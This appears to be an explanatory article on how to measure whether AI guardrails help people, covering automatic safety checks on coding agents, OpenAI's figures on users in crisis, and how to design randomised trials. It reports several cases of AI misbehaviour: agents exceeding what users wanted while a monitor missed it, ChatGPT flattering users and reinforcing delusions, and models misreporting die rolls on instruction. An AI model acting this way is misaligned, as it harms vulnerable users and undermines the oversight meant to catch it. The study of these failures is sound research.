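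Anthropic has since automated most of these decisions. In "auto mode", now the default for most individual and team users, an automatic check blocks actions it classifies as too risky. The check stopped 89 per cent of the planted commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

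The automatic check fails in a different way from a tired human. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who have left routine decisions to the software for months may be less practised at spotting a dangerous one.

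## What do current safety measurements leave out?

Companies mostly judge a guardrail by what the model says, since they can record every reply. A full evaluation would also look at what people do afterwards, including on other systems. That gives five levels of measurement:

| Level | Question | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | What does the system say? | Refusal accuracy, over-refusal rate, rate of undesired replies |
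| Next step | What does the user do next? | Rephrasing, leaving, complaining, following a helpline link |
| Following weeks | How does the user's behaviour change? | Return visits, hours of use, flagged conversations per week |
| Outcome | What happens to the user or other people? | Loneliness, injuries, money lost to fraud |
| Other systems | What moves elsewhere? | Use of other chatbots by people who met the guardrail |

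Refusal accuracy is the share of test requests that a model handles correctly, by declining harmful ones and answering harmless ones. A model could avoid helping with any harmful request by declining everything, so developers also report over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than earlier models.

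The rate of undesired replies measures how often replies break the developer's policy, for example by agreeing with a user's delusion. In the Astra tests, a reply passes if OpenAI's policies don't forbid it, so a curt refusal and a careful partial answer could get the same mark, although people react to them very differently.

The number of flagged conversations depends on both what users write and what the company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Staff can also check only a limited number of flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not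 keep up with the messages it had to review.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, and published the results that month.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
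|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on hard test conversations, graded by software | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall on hard conversations, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15 per cent of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week. This estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their distress or helped them.

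OpenAI's estimates are also uncertain, because software that looks for something rare can easily produce more false alarms than true cases. Suppose that 70 users in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software catches 63 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The software will flag about 163 people, about 100 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

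The three ways of measuring undesired replies gave quite different results. For psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell by 89 per cent on the software-graded test, 65 per cent in real use and 39 per cent according to clinicians. Part of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to define an undesired reply, so a high score from the software may partly mean that the model had learned OpenAI's rules, which clinicians don't necessarily share. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of replies.

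The hard tests may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but in different conversations, would do better on such a test.

OpenAI reported how much the rate of undesired replies to users in distress fell in real use, but not the rate itself. A 65 per cent fall could be from 20 to 7 per cent, or from 2 to 0.7 per cent. The hard tests can't be used to estimate the rate in real use, because the company deliberately chose difficult conversations for them.

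OpenAI's figures support its claim that ChatGPT broke its guidelines less often. They don't show whether the better replies helped the people who got them, or whether those people called a crisis line, stopped confiding in the chatbot or moved to another one.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

The company has since improved its measurements of replies. In May 2026 it described a system that keeps short notes about serious warning signs for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies increased by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI again left out the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30.

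OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This comparison can't show whether people would confide less if they knew ChatGPT was keeping notes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives absolute rates. The company took real conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI predicted that replies breaking its mental health policy would fall by roughly 40 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of all replies (both rounded). It tested several kinds of content without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

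This method has a big advantage over a collection of hard cases, because the conversations are close to what people really ask. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that the company can also check its predictions against what happens after release. However, every message from the user was a response to the old model, and the simulation ends with the new model's reply, so it cannot show what the user would have done next. It also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and people with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to opt out.

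In August, OpenAI's tests of an update to ChatGPT gave conflicting results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the update's system card, describes a test in which software plays a distressed user who responds to what the model says. In that test, unacceptable replies about self-harm rose from 3.3 per cent with the previous default model to 9.9 per cent with the update. The two models did about equally well on fixed conversations about self-harm, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried the update online. The company released the update and said it would investigate the disparity.

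The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and real users may rarely push the model this way. But a test that scores one reply to a fixed conversation can miss problems that develop later. In the 2026 referral audit, for example, nearly all the chatbots began with a referral and then behaved very differently.

Independent researchers have found similar progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results make it less likely that OpenAI's improvement appears only in its own tests, but Transluce, like OpenAI, measured only the models' replies.

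Even a benchmark named for AI's effects on people may end up measuring only the model's replies. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, criticise existing evaluations for measuring what models can do rather than how they affect users. Their own scores come from 48,540 simulated conversations with no human users, so they don't directly measure effects on people either.

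### Has any developer published user outcomes?

No developer appears to have published evidence that a change to its crisis replies left users better or worse off. The closest work is OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that included a controlled trial. It examined how using ChatGPT affected well-being, not whether a guardrail helped users.

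*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article reproduced by MIT Media Lab, reports that the study's troubling findings about heavy users led safety researchers to propose a guardrail: reminders to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside for months. It had added break reminders by October 2025, but its report that month gave no figures on whether people took the breaks or benefited from them.

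OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement" with its parental controls, but engagement measures whether families use the controls, not whether their children are safer. For coding agents, Anthropic's comparison of serious harm with and without manual approval comes closer to measuring outcomes, because much of the damage happens in files that the agent has changed.

Academic research hasn't filled the gap. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers identified 22 kinds of harm but concluded that researchers still don't know how often false information, bias and excessive agreement with users occur or how they affect people.

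### When fewer flags don't mean fewer cases

Suppose that a company changes how its chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts, and the number of conversations its software flags then falls from 1,000 a week to 600. The company could report a 40 per cent improvement. To check, it has reviewers read a random sample of the roughly 100,000 conversations a week that the software didn't flag, without telling them which came before the change. They find that the share containing suicidal thoughts has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. Ignoring false alarms for simplicity, the weekly totals are:

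| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 1,000 | 600 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 500 |
| All cases | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Share of cases flagged | 83% | 55% |

The number of flags fell by 40 per cent, while the true number of cases fell by 8 per cent. Most of the drop in flags came from the software missing more cases, perhaps because users had learned to avoid the words that triggered a crisis message.

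Even that 8 per cent is uncertain, because the company has to estimate the missed cases from a sample. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations from before the change and 10,000 from after it, they would expect to find about 20 cases in the first sample and 50 in the second. The estimated fall of 100 cases would have a margin of error of about 160, so the company could rule out a 40 per cent improvement but couldn't tell whether cases had fallen at all. Reviewers will also miss people who hide their thoughts completely, so the true number of missed cases may be higher in both periods.

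### People who leave disappear from the data

The 100 cases that seem to have disappeared might also be people who stopped using the chatbot. They may have recovered, found human help or taken the same thoughts to another company's system. The first company's records would look the same whichever of these happened.

When users leave, the average for those who remain can improve even if nobody gets better. Suppose 300 of 1,000 distressed users are getting worse. A new guardrail annoys 200 users so much that they leave, including 150 of those getting worse. Of the 800 who stay, 150 (19 per cent) are getting worse, down from 30 per cent. A survey of current users would show a large improvement, although all 300 are still getting worse.

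A company can see that an account is no longer active, but not why the person stopped using it. It also can't follow someone who used the service without an account or opened a new one. This is a particularly serious problem for guardrails, because the people who react most strongly to one may be the most likely to leave.

Satisfaction surveys don't solve this, since users who have left don't answer them. A good guardrail can also annoy the people it helps. The man in Tang and colleagues' interviews who came to appreciate a refusal would probably have given it a low score at the time.

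Harmful replies can be popular too. A person with an eating disorder may be happy with a dangerous diet plan. In 2025 ChatGPT began flattering its users and encouraging some people's delusions, and users who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to complain. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI blames the company for not running the right tests.

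OpenAI has described a method in which AI models read conversations for complaints and subtle changes in the user's tone. In some cases the models found problems that users didn't seem to have noticed. This method gives companies some information about how users react to a response, but it can't show what happens after the conversation ends.

### Why developers measure replies anyway

Measuring replies is cheap and fast. A company can run thousands of test conversations overnight and fix a problem before anyone uses the model, whereas outcomes take weeks or years to appear. Transluce points out that simulation avoids exposing real people in crisis to a model that may be unsafe. Simulation also lets researchers test every model with the same simulated user, which they can't do with real people.

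The worst outcomes are also rare, which makes them hard to study. If one user in 10,000 died by suicide each year, a year-long trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate. A company that waited for such evidence would leave obvious faults unfixed.

Tests with simulated users also protect privacy. To find out what happened to a real user, a company would have to contact them later, examine their health records or track them on other services. Many users would object, and some might conceal more from the chatbot if they knew they were being followed up, which is the behaviour the measurement was meant to detect.

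Developers also have much more control over what their models say than over what users do. A user's loneliness may get worse because of a divorce, but a reply that explains how to hide an eating disorder is the developer's responsibility whatever happens next. For failures like that, counting bad replies is useful even without evidence about outcomes.

Transluce measured 14 kinds of behaviour and describes half as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half were more exploratory. A better score on a validated behaviour gives some reason to expect that users will benefit, even if nobody follows them up. There is much less reason to expect this for an exploratory behaviour, because nobody knows whether the desired reply helps.

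## How can a designer test whether a guardrail works?

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a crisis line number to anyone who mentions suicide. Its designers have a new version that also asks what would stop the person from calling and responds to the answer. Trials of similar changes on Koko and the Dutch helpline's website had different results, so the company can't rely on earlier research to predict whether the new version will help. It has to run its own test and should make most of the important decisions before the test begins.

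### From a purpose to a set of measures

The designers should start by stating the guardrail's purpose as a change in people's lives, such as more people with suicidal thoughts talking to someone trained to help them, and fewer people hurting themselves. "Show every user at risk a crisis number" is inadequate as a purpose because the chatbot achieves it as soon as it sends the message.

They can then write down every step that has to happen between the message and that result. The user has to mention the thoughts, the software has to recognise them, and the user has to read the referral and contact the service. Somebody then has to answer, and the conversation has to leave the user safer.

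Putting rough numbers on each step helps designers see where an improvement would do the most good. Jaroszewski and colleagues report that Koko's detector caught 64 per cent of the posts that trained readers had classed as a crisis. Suppose 1,000 people in danger write to a chatbot with an equally good detector. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of those who see the referral call, 80 per cent of callers get through, and the conversation helps half of those who do. The referral then helps about 26 people. A perfect detector would raise that to 40. Doubling the share who call instead would raise it to about 51.

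The last two steps are outside the company's control. If a crisis line can't answer the calls it already gets, a more persuasive message will only lengthen the queue.

Next, the designers list the responses that could break the chain and choose a measure for each:

| Possible response | Measure |
|---|---|
| The user avoids the words that bring up the referral | Suicidal thoughts in a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag |
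| The user skips a message they have seen before | Contacts with the helpline after a first referral and after later ones |
| The user feels rejected and leaves | Account activity, and a survey sent outside the app |
| The user turns to another chatbot | Survey questions about other services |
| The user clicks the link but never speaks to anyone | Conversations counted by the helpline, not clicks |

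These cover every level of measurement beyond the reply itself except the final outcome, for which the company also needs a measure of self-harm.

The company can count contacts with the helpline without identifying anyone. Each version of the referral could give a different phone number or web link for the same helpline, which would report only the total for each. This count includes people who have stopped using the chatbot but misses those who call another service or talk to a relative, so the company should also ask users what they did.

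People's stated intentions are a poorer measure than what they do. In the Koko trial, only 69 per cent of those who said they were "very likely" to use a crisis service later reported using one. In the Dutch trial, the tailored message raised people's stated intentions but not their use of the link.

The designers should also name one main measure in advance. If they test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the new version affects none of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to show an effect. In the running example, the main measure could be whether a person contacts a crisis service within 30 days.

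### Choosing a comparison

The designers now need something to compare the new version with. They can choose from several designs:

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted audit | How the chatbot replies to fixed messages | How people respond |
| Simulated users | How a longer conversation might go wrong | Whether real people would behave that way |
| Laboratory experiment | How volunteers respond to different versions | How people respond in a real crisis, or after months of use |
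| Randomised rollout | The effect on real users, including their reactions | Effects that appear after the test ends |
| Staggered rollout | The effect while some users are still waiting for the change | Slow effects that appear once everyone has it |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether behaviour changed when the guardrail arrived | Whether the guardrail caused the change |

An audit or a simulation is a good first test because it can find obvious faults before anyone in danger encounters them. An audit might show that the new version asks its question but leaves out the phone number, while a simulation might show that that version keeps asking after the user has answered. Neither can show whether more people get help, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* acknowledges that this question needs experiments.

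A before-and-after comparison uses real users, but other things change at the same time as the guardrail. Suppose 10 per cent of people who got a referral in March contacted a crisis service, and 13 per cent did in April, after the new version of the guardrail arrived. The new version may have caused the rise, but so could exam season, a television drama about suicide or an update to the model.

In a staggered rollout, the company introduces the new version in some regions before others, ideally in random order. If contacts also rose from 10 to 12 per cent in regions that had not yet received it, the new version probably accounts for only one point of the three-point rise. The seat-belt studies made similar comparisons, but the order was not random because US states chose their own dates.

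A randomised rollout is usually the best test. The company randomly assigns each user to one version, so the two groups should be alike apart from the version they get, and exam season affects both. The difference between the groups is then the net effect after people have reacted, so the designers don't have to estimate each term in the offset formula. When a controlled experiment isn't possible, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), an encyclopedia article, recommends observational studies, in which researchers only watch what people do.

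Observational evidence can be particularly misleading about referrals, because people in the worst state may be the most likely to use a site that offers treatment. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* (2022) suggests that screening websites that refer people to in-person treatment could put them at greater risk of suicidal intent, but this finding may instead reflect who uses those sites. The study calls for large randomised trials.

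### Why heavy users' problems don't prove cause

Even a randomised trial can produce observational findings. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person at random to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

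People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers did not assign how long people spent, which ranged from an average of 1 minute a day to nearly 28, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. A company therefore can't conclude from this result that a daily time limit would make its users less lonely.

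Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that adjustment can't account for what happened to them during the study. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also use ChatGPT more. The extra use would then be a sign of the loneliness rather than its cause.

Time spent also complicates the comparison between text and voice. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people using text averaged 4.4. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that voice users were slightly less lonely. But if extra use makes people lonelier, the adjustment would hide a harm that the voice caused by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to offer the voice needs to compare everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for anything the version may have changed.

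The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. To test a time limit, a company would have to impose it on randomly chosen users and follow both them and users without the limit.

### Randomise at the first trigger, then follow everyone

In the running example, the company should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one version. Users often start new conversations, so assigning by conversation could show the same person both versions, and nobody could tell which had influenced them.

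The best time to assign a person to one of the two versions is when the software first detects suicidal thoughts, because everyone has had the same experience until then. Koko instead assigned people when they signed up, because its existing software worked that way. Of the 39,450 people it assigned, only 1,580 (4 per cent) went on to write a post that the detector classed as a crisis. Jaroszewski and colleagues left out the rest, which was safe because the two versions of the app were identical until that post, so a person's version could not affect whether they were included.

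Researchers call this trigger analysis. In *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (2015), Deng and Hu describe two forms they used at Microsoft. One includes only the sessions in which a feature appears, and the other includes everything a person does after first encountering the feature.

A crisis referral needs the second form. Users who have learned to hide their suicidal thoughts will no longer trigger the referral, so an analysis of triggered sessions would leave out the behaviour designers most need to see. If a test compares a guardrail with no guardrail, the software also has to record when the guardrail would have appeared in the group without it.

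The company should then follow everyone it assigned, including those who ignore the question, close the chat or delete the app. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Without it, people who leave would be missing from the results, as they are from a company's ordinary records.

Looking only at people who answered the new question may mislead, even though only they got its full benefit, because people willing to answer may also be more willing to call. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* warns that comparisons like this depend on unverifiable assumptions about people who answer and people who don't.

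Following everyone is hard. Many people in the Koko trial didn't answer the follow-up survey. They were slightly more likely to be at high risk than those who did, though this difference could be due to chance. Jaroszewski and colleagues estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each person and got nearly the same result. That method assumes that people who didn't answer behaved like similar people who did.

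Designers can also work out how wrong this assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 30 per cent of the missing people in the group with the extra questions had used a crisis service. The benefit would then disappear if about 37 per cent of the missing people in the other group had done so. A gap that large is quite possible, which is a good reason to count contacts at the helpline as well as sending a survey.

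Assigning individuals can also fail if users influence one another. If people with one version post advice online about which words to avoid, people with the other version can follow it. The company could reduce this influence by assigning whole regions or schools to one version. But pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so 50 pupils from one school provide less information than 50 from different schools. The usual correction multiplies the number of pupils needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pupils in each school and *ρ* measures how alike pupils at the same school are. With 50 pupils per school and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the test needs about twice as many pupils as it would if they were assigned individually.

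### How many people does a test need?

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't, counting errors in both directions. To compare two percentages, they need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The percentages below are invented:

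| What the company wants to detect | Old version | New version | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise in help-seeking | 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |
| A fall in a rare harm | 0.10% | 0.08% | About 352,000 |
| The same rise in help-seeking, when only a fifth of those assigned ever get a referral | 10% | 10.4% | About 90,000 |

In the first two cases the new version changes the outcome by a fifth, but detecting the change in the rare harm takes about 92 times as many people. A test's ability to detect a change depends mostly on how many times the outcome occurs. Among 3,800 people with the old version, about 380 would seek help, while it would take 352,000 people to produce a similar number of cases of the rare harm.

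The third case shows how assigning people too early increases the number a trial needs. Suppose the company assigns users at sign-up and analyses them all together, but only a fifth ever mention suicidal thoughts. If help-seeking rises by 2 points among that fifth and stays at 10 per cent among the others, it rises by only 0.4 points across the whole group. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a difference one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many people. (The figure here is closer to 23, because the outcome also varies slightly less.) In the Koko trial, where 4 per cent of users triggered the detector, the same calculation gives about 625 times as many.

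People who get the new version but ignore its question also shrink the difference between the groups. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* describes three cancer trials that had to revise their sample sizes because the share of patients who declined the treatment differed from what the researchers had expected. The company should therefore base its sample size on the effect it expects among everyone assigned, and check early in the test how many people answer the question.

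Unanswered surveys raise the required sample size again. If only 41 per cent of people reply, as in the Koko trial, the company has to assign more than 9,000 people to each group to hear from 3,800. The extra people make the estimate more precise, but they don't reduce the risk that those who reply differ from those who don't.

The largest companies could easily run the help-seeking test, which needs fewer than 8,000 people in all. *A/B Testing*, a textbook chapter, notes that a typical test on a large online service can recruit millions of people, and OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The test of a rare harm would need about 705,000 people, and the company would have to find out what happened to each of them.

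A smaller company could make help-seeking its main measure and pool its data on self-harm with other companies. More calls to a crisis line are a good sign, but the company should not claim they prove that fewer people hurt themselves.

### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

People who have spent months on a guardrail can usually find some measure on which it seems to work. To guard against this, the company should write down what it will do in response to each possible result, and publish the plan before the test starts. It also has to choose the smallest improvement worth having. For the crisis referral, the plan might look like this:

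| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Contacts rise, and no other measure gets clearly worse | Keep the new version and give it to everyone |
| Contacts rise, but more people leave or hide their thoughts | Change the wording and test it again |
| The test rules out a rise of even 1 point | Go back to the old version |
| The test can't rule out either a fall or a worthwhile rise | Extend the test |
| Contacts fall, or more people come to harm | Remove the new version at once |

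An uncertain result does not prove that a guardrail makes no difference. With 3,800 people in each group, the estimated change in help-seeking has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If help-seeking rose by 0.5 points in the test, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.9. The company would need a larger test to know whether the new version was useless or nearly as good as it had hoped.

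The same applies to side effects. A small test may have too little data to show a significant increase in the number of people who hide their thoughts, even if there is one. The plan should therefore state how large an increase the test must rule out before the company releases the new version to everyone.

### A tutor that wouldn't give the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested an AI guardrail with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The school had placed students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three ways to practise maths. Some students used only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version with a guardrail, an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without books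 or computers.

| | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with the guardrail | 127% higher | About the same |

Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have seemed to help. Students' opinions would also have been misleading, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded one thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The researchers found the harm because they tested students without the chatbot. A company testing a crisis referral likewise has to find out what people do after they leave the conversation.

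The textbook group was just as important, because it showed that students with the guarded chatbot did no better in the exam than students with no AI, though the margin of error runs from about 9 per cent worse to about 7 per cent better. Without that group, the experiment would have shown only that the guardrail was better than no guardrail.

Bastani and colleagues also kept everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, even though students in five class sessions didn't get what the researchers had planned, for example because laptops arrived late. They hired independent graders so that teachers' expectations would not affect the scores.

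The experiment can't show for certain which part of the guardrail worked. The guarded chatbot withheld answers, but it also had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. Further analysis suggests that students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less mainly because they relied on it to do the work, not because its errors misled them. A fourth group, with a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them out freely, would have tested this directly. Students also took each exam in the same session as the practice, so the results don't show what they remembered months later.

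A guardrail's value also depends on whether there is a harm to prevent. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a similar three-way comparison among 334 university students. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, and some could use it freely. AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading, so a school can't assume from the Turkish results that every AI tutor needs the same restriction.

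### Guardrail wording and dishonest requests

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared different wordings of a guardrail. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report the results of ten die rolls. Higher reported numbers earned people more money, so they could profit by asking the agent to lie. The researchers then gave four language models the instructions from people who had wanted the agent to cheat as much as possible. Without an added guardrail, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent.

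The researchers tested three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system's instructions or at the end of the person's. For the three newer models, only the ban at the end of the person's instructions made honesty the usual response. It also worked best overall when the researchers repeated the test with a tax evasion task.

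A company could use these results to choose a wording, but they don't show how much cheating the guardrail would prevent in practice. People had finished writing their instructions before the researchers added the messages, so nobody could respond to a refusal by rewriting the request, choosing another model or reporting the rolls themselves. The researchers could measure those responses by showing people the refusal, letting them try again in any of these ways and counting the false reports at the end.

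Another experiment in the same paper is a better model for such a test, because it measured how people responded to a change in design. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the die rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote an explicit rule for each number and about 50 per cent of those who chose examples for the program to learn from. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. A company that tested only how well each program followed its instructions would have missed this difference.

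### Testing on people in danger

A company can't ethically test a crisis referral against no referral, because some people in the second group might have survived if they had been given a number to call. It can compare two versions of the referral that both include the number. The Koko and Dutch trials also offered both groups a way to get help, so neither could show whether a referral is better than nothing.

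Protecting participants can also make the results harder to interpret. Koko did not show its menu of reasons to people who said they were very likely to use a crisis service, because reading it might have delayed them. The comparison group was not asked how likely they were to use one, so Jaroszewski and colleagues could not identify the reluctant users in that group or separate the effect of the menu from the effect of the question. Avoiding a possible delay for people who were ready to call was worth this loss of information.

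Withholding a guardrail from some users is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps and going without it isn't dangerous. A reminder to take a break is a good example. If the reminder turns out to upset lonely users, a trial will have exposed only half its participants to it, whereas a full launch would have exposed everyone.

Consent is difficult in either case. The Dutch researchers invited visitors to their website to take part, gave them an information letter and accepted only people who said they were at least 16. Koko relied on terms of use that let it share users' posts for research, and it routinely gave people different versions of its app. Users who accept such terms may not realise that they have agreed to take part in a mental health experiment. Koko didn't record ages, but in a separate survey its users' average age was 18, so many participants in the trial may have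 been children.

The Dutch approach gives people a real choice, but it attracts volunteers, who may be more open to help than others. It is also hard to use during a conversation about suicide, where a consent form could make someone leave. A company could tell all users in advance that it tests different safety messages, let them opt out, and ask separately for permission to contact them later. Under-18s need extra protection, but asking for a parent's permission is not always suitable, because some teenagers have not told their parents how they feel.

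Some ways of protecting privacy limit what researchers can learn. For example, anonymity kept the Dutch team from following people up, although separate phone numbers would still have provided totals. If a company needs health records to measure self-harm, an independent body could link them to the two groups and give the company only the combined results. The company should also agree not to use the data for advertising or to train its models.

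The plan also needs rules for stopping early. If a company checks the results five times and stops as soon as one check passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. Researchers therefore require stronger evidence at each early check. They can require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, since stopping a useful version too soon usually does less damage than continuing a dangerous one. An independent committee should see the results as they come in and be able to end the test, because the designers have a stake in the outcome.

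Outside reviewers should approve the plan before anyone gets the new version. A medical ethics committee approved the Dutch study. For the Koko trial, Harvard's review board approved the analysis of existing anonymous data. That kind of approval can protect people's data, but it comes too late to stop a harmful message from reaching them. The reviewers of a chatbot trial should include clinicians and people who have been suicidal, who may notice that a question meant to be helpful sounds like an accusation.
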